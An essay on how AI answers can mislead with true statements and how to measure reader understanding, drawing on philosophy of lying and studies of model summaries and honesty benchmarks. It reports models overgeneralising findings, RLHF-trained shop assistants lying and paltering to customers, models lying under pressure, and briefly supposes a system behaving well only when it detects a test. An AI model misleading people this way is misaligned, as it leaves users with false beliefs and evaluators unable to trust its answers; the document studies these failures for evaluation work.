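# Accurate AI answers that mislead, and how to measure understanding

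## What it means to mislead with true statements, and what it means to understand a topic

A common way to evaluate an AI system's answer is to check its statements one at a time. This catches false statements, but it can miss answers in which every statement is true and the reader still comes away with a false picture of the topic, because of what the answer omits or what a reasonable person infers from what it includes. Philosophers of language call this misleading, and have studied it in human speakers. Epistemologists, who study knowledge, have separately examined how understanding a topic differs from merely memorising facts about it. Evaluators of AI answers need both bodies of work, the first to describe how an answer misleads and the second to describe what a good answer would help the reader achieve.

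### An invented example

Here is an invented example; its figures describe no real test. A user asks an AI system whether to take a screening test for a certain disease. Among 1,000 people over ten years, the numbers are these:

| Per 1,000 people over ten years | Without screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Die of the disease | 5 | 4 |
| Receive a diagnosis | 10 | 40 |
| Are alive five years after diagnosis | 6 | 36 |
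| Five-year survival | 60% | 90% |

Of the 40 people who receive a diagnosis with screening, 30 have disease that would never have harmed them. The system's answer contains six claims, all of them true:

1. Screening cuts deaths from the disease by 20%.
2. With screening, five-year survival rises from 60% to 90%.
3. Screening finds the disease earlier.
4. The test is quick.
5. Many countries offer it.
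6. Some people need follow-up tests.

Each of these is an atomic claim, the smallest statement that a checker can separately mark true or false. The answer leaves out the absolute death counts (5 and 4 in 1,000) and the 30 harmless cases.

The rise in five-year survival from 60% to 90% comes entirely from the harmless cases that screening adds. Five-year survival divides the people still alive by the people with a diagnosis, and screening has quadrupled the number of diagnoses. Harmless disease kills nobody, so all 30 harmless cases count as survivors. Excluding them leaves 10 people, of whom 6 are alive after five years, which is the same 60% as without screening. The two percentages describe different groups, but a reader will naturally subtract one from the other and conclude that screening saves 30 people in every 100. The third claim encourages this conclusion because it supplies a mechanism: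 doctors catch the disease early, so patients live.

Screening prevents one death per 1,000 people, so a reader who believes it prevents 30 per 100 has overestimated the benefit by a factor of 300. A more careful reader may notice that survival rates apply only to patients, and conclude that screening saves 30% of the people it diagnoses. That would be 12 of the 40, which is still twelve times too many. The first claim corrects neither mistake, because 20% of an unstated number could be large or tiny. The harm described in the sixth claim is a second appointment, but the larger harm is that 30 people in 1,000 become patients, and perhaps undergo treatment, without benefit.

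Someone who knew all the figures might still reasonably want the test for the one chance in 1,000. But the reader is mistaken about how much the test helps, whether or not she decides to have it.

### Lying, misleading and deceiving

No definition of lying is universally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) restates the most widely accepted one, which is that to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. This definition depends on what the speaker believes, so a lie can be true by accident. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade to fool his interrogators, and the comrade turns out to be hiding there. Some philosophers, including the philosopher of language Jennifer Saul, don't require an intention to deceive. On Saul's definition,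 irony, metaphor and slips of the tongue aside, a speaker lies if she says something she believes to be false while taking herself to be in a setting where speakers vouch for what they say.

Philosophers call it paltering when someone deliberately misleads with a true statement. In a standard example, Mary's boyfriend, John, asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also went out with him last night. Her answer leads John to believe, falsely, that she hasn't seen Valentino.

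The usual explanation of why this works on John comes from Paul Grice, the British philosopher who introduced the term implicature for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal content of the words. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes saying what is relevant and saying enough of it. John asked a question, so he treats the remark about mononucleosis as an answer, and it can only be an answer if Valentino was too ill to see anyone. The reader of the screening answer reasons in the same way. She asked whether to take the test, so if the answer contains a survival rate, she assumes that the rate bears on her decision, and if it doesn't warn her about harmless cases, she assumes that there is nothing to warn her about. The omission misleads her because she trusts the answer to be sufficient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying, a minority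 of philosophers would call a knowingly false implicature a lie. But as Saul observes in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, even people who disagree about whether misleading is morally better than lying agree that there is a distinction.

Deceiving someone requires that they end up believing something false, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. A person can also deceive by keeping silent, but on the traditional definition lying requires a statement. Philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intentional. Many think it must, and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. Others, including Joseph Ellin, allow for inadvertent deception. Ellin's definition in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts both misleading true statements and the deliberate withholding of information as deception. The first usage suits AI answers better because it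 lets us call an answer "misleading" without assuming anything about anyone's purposes.

Unintentional misleading has had less attention. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, a set of slides about misleading statistics, describes one form of it, negligent misleading, as making a claim that is likely to mislead without taking sufficient care to make sure that it is not. In her example, Fred, a public health official, knows that COVID-19 tests are in short supply. He truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 rates are declining, without considering what this will suggest to people who have not heard about the shortage. The screening answer misleads in much the same way, since five-year survival rises because doctors diagnose more people, just as confirmed cases fall because laboratories test fewer. In both cases, the audience mistakes an effect of the amount of testing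 for a change in the disease.

Saul also describes cases in which nobody was careless. One involves Benford's law, which describes how often each digit turns up in certain sets of numbers. Analysts sometimes use departures from the law as a sign of election fraud. Mebane, an expert on the law, wrote in 2006 that the test deserved to be taken seriously as a way to detect fraud, and in its full context this claim misled no one. In 2020, election officials truthfully reported precinct totals for Joe Biden whose first digits departed from the law. The law does not apply to first digits of precinct totals, partly because precincts are small, but people put the two true claims together and concluded that somebody had stolen the election. Mebane then published a correction. The case suggests that one cannot tell whether a sentence misleads from the sentence alone, because that depends on who reads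 it, what they read alongside it, and how much they already know.

### Why an evaluator can leave intent out

An evaluator can grade the screening answer without settling what it would mean for a language model to intend something, which is far from clear. Lying and deceiving, as defined above, depend on the speaker's state of mind, which does not appear in the text of an answer. But the evaluator can study readers to find out whether they are likely to form a false belief. A reader who thinks that screening saves 30 in 100 is equally wrong whether the system was steering her towards the test, was careless, or had no purposes at all. In each case, the answer can be corrected by adding the death counts and the harmless cases.

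Saul's notion of negligence needs a small adjustment for grading answers, because it includes the speaker's failure to take sufficient care. How much care is sufficient varies with the speaker's role. In a companion example about an unchecked rumour that turns out to be false, Saul thinks Fred is negligent for announcing it at a press conference, but that Bob the bartender, who repeats it to a friend, perhaps is not. For grading, the clause that matters is "likely to mislead", and the speaker's role affects only how strict the standard is. An AI system that people consult about medical tests seems closer to Fred than to Bob.

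Scoring a single answer without considering intent leaves out information about how the system will behave elsewhere. A system that misled people in pursuit of a goal would probably do so wherever that goal was at stake, and might behave well when it detected a test. Intent therefore matters for prediction, as it does for blame, but it can be set aside when judging whether a particular answer leaves a particular reader with a false belief.

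### Knowing many facts and understanding how they fit

If the reader memorised all six claims, she would, in an obvious sense, know a fair amount about the screening test without understanding it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* opens with the same contrast, using the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook. It adds that someone who understands a lot but knows hardly anything is much harder to imagine.

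Jonathan Kvanvig, whose 2003 discussion shaped much of the later debate, argues that a person can know pieces of information one at a time, but understanding a subject requires grasping the "explanatory and other coherence-making relationships" among them. Catherine Elgin also holds that what we understand is a comprehensive and coherent body of information. She, Henk de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld stress what grasping it allows a person to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates their view with car mechanics who understand engines. They can make sense of an engine they have never seen, and can anticipate which changes in one part will affect another and which will not. We can call what they grasp the structure of the topic, meaning how its facts bear on one another, which of them cause or outweigh others, and under what conditions each holds. In the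 screening case, the structure includes the fact that survival rates depend on how many harmless cases doctors find, while death counts do not.

Kvanvig and Elgin disagree about which false beliefs are compatible with understanding, and this matters for grading answers. Kvanvig lets a person who understands a subject hold false beliefs at its edges but none at its centre. On his view the misled reader does not understand screening, because few beliefs about screening are more central than the size of its benefit. Elgin thinks a person can hold a false central belief and still have some understanding. A seven-year-old who believes that humans descended from apes is wrong, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape. Yet the child has some grasp of evolution, and a better one than someone who thinks that humans did not evolve. If Elgin is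 right, an answer containing a false simplification can leave a reader with more understanding than an answer with no false statements. Critics reply that competent people treat simplifications as useful fictions and so do not really hold the false belief. That seems right about scientists who use the ideal gas law, but it is less convincing about young children.

Coherence is not enough for understanding. The misled reader has a coherent picture in which early detection leads to early treatment, and early treatment to more survivors. Epistemologists call this state intelligibility or subjective understanding, and conspiracy theorists have it too. It can feel just like real understanding. De Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gets its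 lift when they are quite wrong. So asking a reader whether she has understood an answer is an unreliable way to find out.

### From Hills's abilities to test questions

Alison Hills's account of understanding converts most directly into a test. She holds that understanding why something is so means having a set of abilities, and that a person can know the reason without having them. For example, someone may accept on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim idea of why owing help makes giving right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six abilities from her 2009 account. Here p is the fact that five-year survival rises from 60% to 90%, q is the reason, that 30 of the 40 people with a diagnosis have harmless disease, and p' and q' are a related fact and its reason. Each ability can be tested with a question.

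1. Following someone else's explanation of p. Offer two explanations, one that cites the harmless cases and one that credits early treatment with all the extra survivors, and ask which fits a fall from 5 deaths to 4.
2. Explaining p in one's own words. Ask why survival goes up by 30 points when only one person fewer dies.
3. Inferring p from q. Announce that a new scan will add many harmless cases to the diagnoses, and ask which way five-year survival will move.
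4. Inferring p' from q'. Suppose that screening turned up 10 harmless cases in place of 30. Survival would then be 16 out of 20, or 80%.
5. Supplying q when given p. Show both survival rates and both death counts, and ask what could account for all four.
6. Supplying q' when given p'. A clinic changes its test, deaths stay at 4 in 1,000, and five-year survival drops from 90% to 75%. A reader who understands will not conclude that care got worse, since a test that finds 6 harmless cases where the old one found 30 gives 12 survivors out of 16.

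Some of these questions are easier than others to answer without understanding the topic. If the AI's answer contains a good explanation, a reader can get the first two questions right, and perhaps the third and fifth, by repeating it. Repetition won't work for the fourth and sixth because their numbers aren't in the text. Hills allows that people have the abilities to varying degrees and that some cases may require further ones, so a graded score would suit her account better than a pass mark. A reader who has only the six original claims has no q to reason with, so she could answer well only if she already knew the missing fact.

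### The reply that understanding is only more knowledge

Many philosophers think Hills has no need to separate understanding from knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argued that understanding is a kind of knowledge and is vulnerable to the same kinds of luck. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, replied to Hills directly that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow because it leaves out what people learn from living through a situation themselves. Sullivan, in *Understanding: Not Know-How*, grants that understanding involves abilities but holds that ordinary knowledge involves abilities of the same kind. For example, to know that a traffic light is red, one must be able to notice when it changes. Christoph Kelp identifies the best possible understanding of a subject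 with complete and maximally well-connected knowledge of it. He also describes a being that knows everything, including what follows from what, but never draws an inference. This case is awkward for Hills's side, because it seems odd to deny that the being understands.

Hills answers that someone could keep adding to their knowledge and still lack the judgement to form new true beliefs in related cases. Those who agree with her need not accept Kelp's case either, because the dispute is about whether knowing everything amounts to understanding everything. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, still ranked the question among the most debated in the field.

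An evaluator can do much of the work without settling this dispute. Neither side thinks that six unconnected facts amount to understanding. If understanding is well-connected knowledge, answering the six questions correctly is good evidence that the reader has the connections, and if it is a set of abilities, the questions test a sample of them directly. The dispute does affect whether a checklist could capture what a good answer should convey. If Sliwa or Kelp is right, it could in principle, provided that it included connections as well as facts ("survival rose because of the harmless cases"). If Hills is right, no list of statements would be enough, and someone would have to observe what readers can work out.

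### Three separate questions

The question "Is this a good answer?" therefore combines at least three others: whether the answer is accurate, whether the reader understands the topic after reading it, and whether the model that produced it understands the topic.

All six claims in the screening answer are true, so its factual precision, the share of its claims that the sources support, is perfect. Its coverage, the share of a list of relevant facts that it contains, depends on whether whoever wrote the list thought of the death counts and the harmless cases. Yet the reader's estimate is wrong by a factor of 300. An epidemiologist could read the same six claims, immediately ask what had happened to the number of diagnoses, and not be misled. Accuracy is a property of the text, so grading it may not show what a particular reader understands.

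We also can't infer much about the model from the reader's failure. The same system might have given the right counts and explained the harmless cases clearly if the user had asked how many fewer people die. Another model might reproduce an excellent patient leaflet, from which the reader learns exactly what she needs, and then fail the fourth question on Hills's list as soon as somebody changed the numbers. A similar gap exists between human teachers and their students. Myles Burnyeat held that a speaker can often pass on knowledge simply by expressing it, but that understanding is not passed on in the same way. A teacher may understand diabetes thoroughly and leave a class of students who do not. Grimm disagrees, pointing out that if you ask why I am late and I tell you "traffic", you understand straight away. But that works because you already know about traffic, and a person who asks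 an AI system about a screening test very often lacks the background needed to understand the answer.

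## How true statements leave a reader with false beliefs

The screening answer misled its reader by leaving out the death counts and the harmless cases, and by giving a survival rate when she needed a death rate. These are two of at least six ways true statements can create a false belief. An evaluator has reason to distinguish them because a check that catches one can easily miss another.

### Six routes

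The examples here are invented, apart from the two about drugs.

A homeowner asks whether a battery will keep her lights on during a power cut. The answer correctly states that the battery stores 10 kilowatt-hours and that her house uses about 10 a day, so she infers that she would have power for a day. But the answer omits that this battery shuts off whenever the grid fails, unless an electrician has fitted a backup switch. Missing conditions are hard to spot because a good answer would also contain the sentences that remain.

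The order of true statements can suggest a cause. For example, an answer about a company's bad year might contain the sentences "The board replaced the chief executive" and "Profits fell", in that order. Readers tend to assume that events appear in the order they happened and that the earlier event helped cause the later one, so they will blame the new chief executive. If the sentences are swapped, the board seems to be reacting to bad results. If profits in fact fell first, the original order misleads, although neither sentence is false or mentions a cause. MontageLie, a test discussed later, reorders true facts in this way.

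Readers generally judge how important a topic is by how much space it gets, so an accurate answer can mislead them through its proportions. Suppose someone is planning a week's hiking in an area where rivers kill far more hikers than bears do. She asks an AI what could go wrong and gets four paragraphs about bears and half a sentence about cold, fast rivers. She will buy bear spray and give no thought to river crossings. Checking the answer against a list of relevant facts would not reveal the problem, because the answer includes them all.

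A true figure can also mislead when it measures something other than what the reader asked about. Suppose a small college runs two courses, one with 10 students and one with 90, and an applicant asks how crowded the lectures are. He is told that the average class size is 50, which is correct when averaged over courses. But he wants to know how many people will be in the room with him, and 90 of the 100 students are in the larger class. Averaged over students, the class size is (10 × 10 + 90 × 90) / 100, or 82. He accepts 50 as his answer because it sounds like a measure of crowding.

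Sometimes an answer states all the relevant facts but leaves out the link between two of them. A patient who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, asks an AI about the drug and her diet. She reads under one heading that the enzyme CYP3A4 breaks the drug down, and under another, among facts about fruit, that grapefruit juice blocks CYP3A4. A pharmacist would infer that the juice lets the drug build up in the blood, but the patient sees the two facts as unrelated and reasonably assumes that the answer would have warned her if combining the drug and the juice were dangerous.

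Finally, an answer can state a finding more broadly than the evidence supports. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) give an example in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. Researchers had concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, at either of two weekly doses, beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar through 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes, without an effect on body mass index. The language model Llama 3.3 70B summarized this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the doses and the 26-week period, and adds a claim about safety. A reader will infer that the drug works for these patients in general, for as long as they take it. This is a borderline case for this topic because it isn't clear whether the broad claim is true. "Dulaglutide is effective" doesn't specify how many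 patients it works for, so a checker could defend the claim if the drug helps some of them.

### Information manipulation and paltering between people

Steven McCornack's *Information Manipulation Theory* (1992), an influential account of how people mislead one another, starts from Grice's four maxims of conversation. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear and orderly (manner). Speakers sometimes break a maxim openly. A referee who praises only a philosophy student's English and attendance expects the reader to notice the gap and conclude that the student is weak at philosophy. McCornack argued that deceptive messages break the maxims covertly. The listener assumes the speaker is following them, and so draws conclusions that would be right if the speaker were.

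Most of the six routes fit this scheme. The battery answer violates the maxim of quantity, and so does the simvastatin answer, if a connection counts as information. The average class size violates relation, and the reordered company history violates manner. The dulaglutide summary violates the half of quality that concerns evidence. The hiking answer is harder to place because it gives too much of one thing and too little of another, though the theory may not require it to fit only one maxim. For grading, the more important difference is that a checker can test quality by comparing one sentence with a source, while the other three maxims concern how a sentence relates to the question, to the sentences around it or to what the answer leaves out.

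McCornack and colleagues also tested how people judge such messages, in an experiment published the same year. People rated messages that broke the maxims as less honest than full disclosure, and judged outright falsehoods most harshly. This matches the common intuition that misleading is a lesser offence than lying, but later work on paltering suggests that the intuition depends a good deal on whether one is the speaker or the person misled. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments, largely about negotiation. Paltering was common among negotiators, and many preferred it to lying with false statements. Those who paltered focused on the truth of their words, while the people they had misled focused on the false impression. Paltering could be effective, but speakers who were caught lost reputation and trust.

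People also judged paltering to be especially unethical when it came in reply to a direct question, and AI systems mostly speak in reply to questions. A developer who defends a misleading answer by saying that every statement in it is true is making the palterer's defence, and a user who acted on the answer will probably be no more persuaded than the negotiators were. People may not react as strongly to a machine, though, since the negotiators were judging someone with an evident motive to mislead them. The next section discusses whether training gives models a habit of paltering.

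### What a reader learns from silence

An answer can change a reader's beliefs by leaving something out. Suppose a reader is considering a treatment and initially thinks there is a 30% chance that it can cause a serious harm. She expects an honest adviser to mention such a harm 90% of the time when it exists, and never to invent one. If she reads an answer that mentions no harm, and she takes it as honest advice, her estimate should fall from 30% to about 4%, even if the harm is real.

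On her assumptions, 300 of every 1,000 treatments like this one cause the harm, and the adviser doesn't mention it for 30 of those. The other 700 are harmless, and the adviser mentions no harm for any of them. So the treatment causes the harm in 30 of the 730 cases where the adviser is silent, or about 4%. The adviser's silence has lowered her estimate from 30% to about 4%.

Now suppose the adviser in fact mentions harms only 20% of the time. It then stays silent about 240 of the 300 harmful treatments, so the chance of harm when it mentions none is 0.24/0.94, or about 26%. The reader thinks it is about 4%.

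In general, if p is the prior probability of harm and m is the rate at which the adviser mentions real harms, the probability of harm after silence is p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)]. Silence therefore multiplies the odds of harm by 1 − m. The reader multiplied them by 0.1 instead of the correct 0.8.

She reasoned correctly. If her adviser mentioned nine harms in ten, 4% would be the right estimate, and she may have good reason to expect that rate after years of dealing with doctors who met it. The whole gap comes from her trust that this adviser does the same. She can't check this from a single answer, because an answer that omits a harm looks the same as an answer about a treatment that has none.

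Minor caveats can make a serious omission worse. Suppose a drug has a serious harm, and a wary reader puts the chance of that harm at 30% and expects the adviser to mention only half of all serious harms. If the answer lists no side effects, her estimate falls to 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. If it lists dry mouth, mild headaches and an occasional rash but omits the serious harm, she decides that the answer is thorough and now expects it to mention 95% of serious harms. Her estimate then falls to 0.015/0.715, or about 2%, so the caveats have moved her further from the truth even though each one was true. If the answer instead said plainly that it does not cover side effects, she would not expect it to mention any harms and her estimate would stay at 30%, leaving her uninformed about the harm but not misled.

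This calculation describes only readers who treat an omission as evidence. Real readers don't do the arithmetic, and many won't notice that a subject is missing. A reader who never considered the possibility of harm has no 30% estimate to revise. The omission leaves her existing false belief in place, which may be just as bad for her decision.

### When an omission misleads

An obvious objection is that every answer leaves out almost everything that could be said. If omission is a fault, then every answer is faulty, and the criticism doesn't separate misleading answers from good ones.

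*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) gives the objection some support. The study compared long answers from four models with experts' responses to questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. Across 75 answers each, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinations or distortions, but 67 of GPT-5's answers and 68 of Gemini's lacked something the experts had included. The experts also left out information that the papers supported, which appeared in 62 of GPT-5's answers and 51 of Gemini's. The models tended to leave out the same things as one another, which suggests a shared pattern, but a count of differences cannot show whether those things mattered.

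A test for misleading omissions therefore has to measure how the missing statement would change a reader's conclusion. Researchers can give the answer to one person likely to ask the question, give a comparable person the same answer with the missing statement added, and record what each concludes. The omission misleads if the second reader's conclusion is closer to the truth by enough to affect what she would do, and if the first reader had good reason to expect the statement, given her question and how complete the answer seemed. Leaving out the backup switch clearly misleads, because mentioning it changes the reader's conclusion from "yes, for a day" to "no". Leaving out the country where the battery is made does not, because knowing it wouldn't change her conclusion. If the reader had no reason to expect the statement, perhaps because the answer was explicitly limited to prices, the answer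 is incomplete but the omission does not mislead.

"Closer to the truth" has to mean closer to what a well-informed person would conclude. This makes the test harder to run, because missing facts can offset each other. Suppose an answer about a tight rail connection omits that the first train usually runs late and that the second train waits for it. Adding only the first fact would lead the reader away from the correct conclusion that they can make the connection. Similarly, a vivid description of a one-in-a-million reaction might change a reader's view a great deal and make it less accurate. An evaluator therefore needs to work out what someone with all the relevant facts would conclude before deciding which omissions misled the reader.

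Whether an answer misleads also depends on the reader, as it did when an epidemiologist read the screening answer, so it is hard to give each answer a single score.

### Overgeneralised findings in AI summaries

Of the ways true statements can mislead, broadening a study's findings has the most direct evidence from AI systems. Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models on 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and on 100 full medical articles, and coded 4,900 summaries. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a quantifier (a "generic", such as "parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

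Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table gives the number of additional broad conclusions in each model's 100 summaries. One prompt asked only for a summary, one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
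| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy led to more broad conclusions from every model that got the request except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones. With the simple request, Llama 2 drew 31 more broad conclusions than the originals, and Llama 3.3 drew 69 more. Claude went from one fewer to 20 more, although its difference from the originals was not statistically significant.

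Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full articles with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarise research for other experts. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers and marketing writers might have done worse than the experts.

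Their abstract describes the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which many readers will take to mean five times the rate. But odds ratios exceed ratios of rates, often by a lot when the outcome is common. For ChatGPT-4o's summaries of abstracts, the odds ratio is 9, while the raw medical counts are 65 against 20, a little over three times as many. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a press statement about the study, goes further and reports inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. That figure comes from one model with one prompt, and the researchers judged only whether the broader claims went beyond the original text, not whether they were warranted.

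The coding also treats mild and serious changes alike. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not" significantly increase them. Another reported that surgeons could safely and successfully perform a procedure on patients with a severe circulation disease of the limbs, and DeepSeek called the procedure a "safe and effective treatment option". The second change could badly mislead a patient, but the first could hardly mislead one at all. The rates measure how often models broaden a claim, but judging how much this matters requires evidence from readers.

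In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions, in different wordings, to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Across all groups, putting a conclusion in the past tense slightly lowered ratings of how widely it applied, by 0.36 points on a five-point scale compared with the generic version. Hedging lowered them by 0.30. Psychologists and biomedical researchers read generics more narrowly than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points, so a specialist may write one without realising how broadly the public will take it. Both models read generics more broadly than laypeople did.

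When Peters and colleagues asked which wording best reports a typical finding, 6% of people chose the bare generic, but ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time. DeepSeek was closer to the human participants and mostly chose "this study suggests". The ratings don't fully separate how broad a sentence sounds from how broadly the reader believes the finding holds. The researchers also didn't repeat the summarising test. The summary rates come from models available by March 2025, and current models could be better or worse.

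A paper's abstract may leave out some of its caution before a model starts to summarise. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model judged the main result of papers in some fields to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. A system that can read only the abstract because of a paywall would start from the more confident version. The study used one model and a small set of journals from one publisher, so this mechanism is plausible rather than established.

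An answer can also include the right caveat but reach a conclusion that doesn't reflect it. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* describes GPT-5 answering whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy use their arms. GPT-5 acknowledged that there were no randomised trials and that all the data were observational, but still answered "yes" when the correct category was "no evidence". It also sometimes confused "no evidence", which means nobody has properly tested the treatment, with "no", which means the treatment doesn't work.

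*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) classes overstatements of scope, exclusivity and certainty as overclaiming. It notes that fact-checkers usually can't check such claims because they are overstated, and that no metric exists specifically for overclaiming. One of the substitutes it uses scores how certain each sentence sounds from 1 to 6, but doesn't measure whether the evidence justifies that certainty.

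AI answers also still contain ordinary errors. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 pairs of outputs from a test of clinical trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a scale from one to three, where higher was better. The outputs scored worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, and next worst on factual accuracy, averaging 2.29. They scored better on selective reporting. Scores from a single annotator are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that misleading truths are the main problem in every task.

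### What deception benchmarks test

In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify these failures alongside outright falsehoods. They define deception as producing outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs. This definition does not require intent, and it includes leaving a reader's existing mistake uncorrected. They distinguish three mechanisms: fabrication, which is producing false content; omission, which is failing to provide relevant true information; and pragmatic distortion, which is misleading with technically true statements through framing, selective emphasis or implicature.

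The battery and simvastatin answers are omissions in this sense, and the company history, the hiking advice and the average class size are pragmatic distortions. Some cases are harder to classify. Shi and colleagues list selective evidence under pragmatic distortion, but selecting some evidence means leaving out the rest, so the screening answer is both an omission and a pragmatic distortion. Overgeneralised findings fall between pragmatic distortion and fabrication, depending on how one interprets the generic statement.

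Shi and colleagues then classified 50 benchmarks by what they test. They report that all 50 test fabrication, 18% test omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion without making it their main focus. Their own listing shows much the same imbalance, but it differs slightly from these figures. It marks AbstentionBench as testing only omission, and it marks ten benchmarks (20%) for omission.

If anything, the 18% overstates how well benchmarks cover omissions like the missing backup switch. AbstentionBench tests whether a model declines to answer questions that have no good answer. Several others in the group cover models that hide information while negotiating or conceal their goals from evaluators. Shi and colleagues say that omission in ordinary claims about the world is under-studied. The three benchmarks that touch on pragmatic distortion are also specialised. WOLF uses a social deduction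 game, ELEPHANT tests whether models flatter users by affirming their framing of a situation, and PersuSafety covers unethical persuasion.

The gap has practical causes. Somebody has to specify what an answer should have included to test for omission, and judge what a reader would infer to test for pragmatic distortion. Shi and colleagues suggest that designers of factual benchmarks add parallel versions that check whether a model reports all the relevant facts and frames them fairly. These versions would need to limit which facts they require, using something like the test for omissions above, or a model could score well by giving its reader too many caveats.

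*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests models for honesty, but it states that it measures explicit falsehoods and not deception by withholding true information. This is a reasonable limit for a test of lying. The benchmark first asks a model about a fact neutrally, to establish what it believes, and then puts it in a situation that gives it a reason to say otherwise. A judge model extracts the position taken in each response, and a program compares the two positions. If they conflict, the benchmark counts it as a lie. Among the ten models whose rates the paper tabulates, lying ranged from 27% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

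One of the example propositions in Ren and colleagues' benchmark concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Suppose a model under pressure to claim a rate below 5% wrote only that poverty had fallen a long way since the 1950s. That is true and gives no figure, so the benchmark would probably record an evasion. Ren and colleagues track evasions separately, but their honesty score is one minus the rate of lying. A model that learned to replace its lies with evasions of this kind would therefore score better, regardless of what its readers came to believe about poverty.

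## Why language models give accurate but misleading answers

A model may leave out something the reader needs because training rewarded the omission, because it doesn't know the missing fact, or because the answer had to be short. These causes need different fixes. Teaching a model more facts won't help if it has learned to withhold bad news. If it doesn't know about the harmless cases in the screening example, changing how raters score its answers won't make it mention them.

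### Rewards from raters who cannot see what is missing

Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A rating can reflect only what the rater notices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters give 4 out of 5 to an answer that includes bad news. They give an answer that hides the bad news 1 if they notice and 5 if they don't. If they notice with probability d, the answer that hides the news has an average rating of 5 − 4d, which is higher than 4 whenever d is below 1/4.

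The same formula applies whether the model hides bad news by lying or by omission, but d may differ between the two. A rater with a search engine might catch 60% of lies, so lying would score 2.6. If she catches only 10% of omissions, omitting would score 4.6. Training on her ratings would push the model away from lying about bad news and towards leaving it out.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how a shop's AI assistant advises customers who are choosing between products. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In the 1,200 scenarios of their Marketplace dataset, the assistant sees all or part of a table of eight features for each product. The customer sees only the prices, and so can check almost nothing the assistant says. The researchers compared two small models, Llama-2-7b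 and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

Outright false claims rose sharply after RLHF. When the cheapest product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed that it had the feature 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% after. When the table didn't show whether the product had the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. This fits the calculation above, since a customer who sees only prices can't detect lies or omissions, so both are rewarded.

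A judge model, o3-mini, also labelled the answers for four kinds of misleading language, including paltering by omission. In Liang and colleagues' example of paltering, a customer wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before RLHF, the assistant correctly recommended Option C, at $302. Afterwards it recommended Option B, at $268, as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement", without mentioning that the table gave no filter type for Option B. The answer also called Option B popular with customers, which nothing in the table supported, so it doesn't mislead through true statements alone.

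| Label | Reported rise after RLHF | Effect on customer's utility, before | Effect on customer's utility, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |
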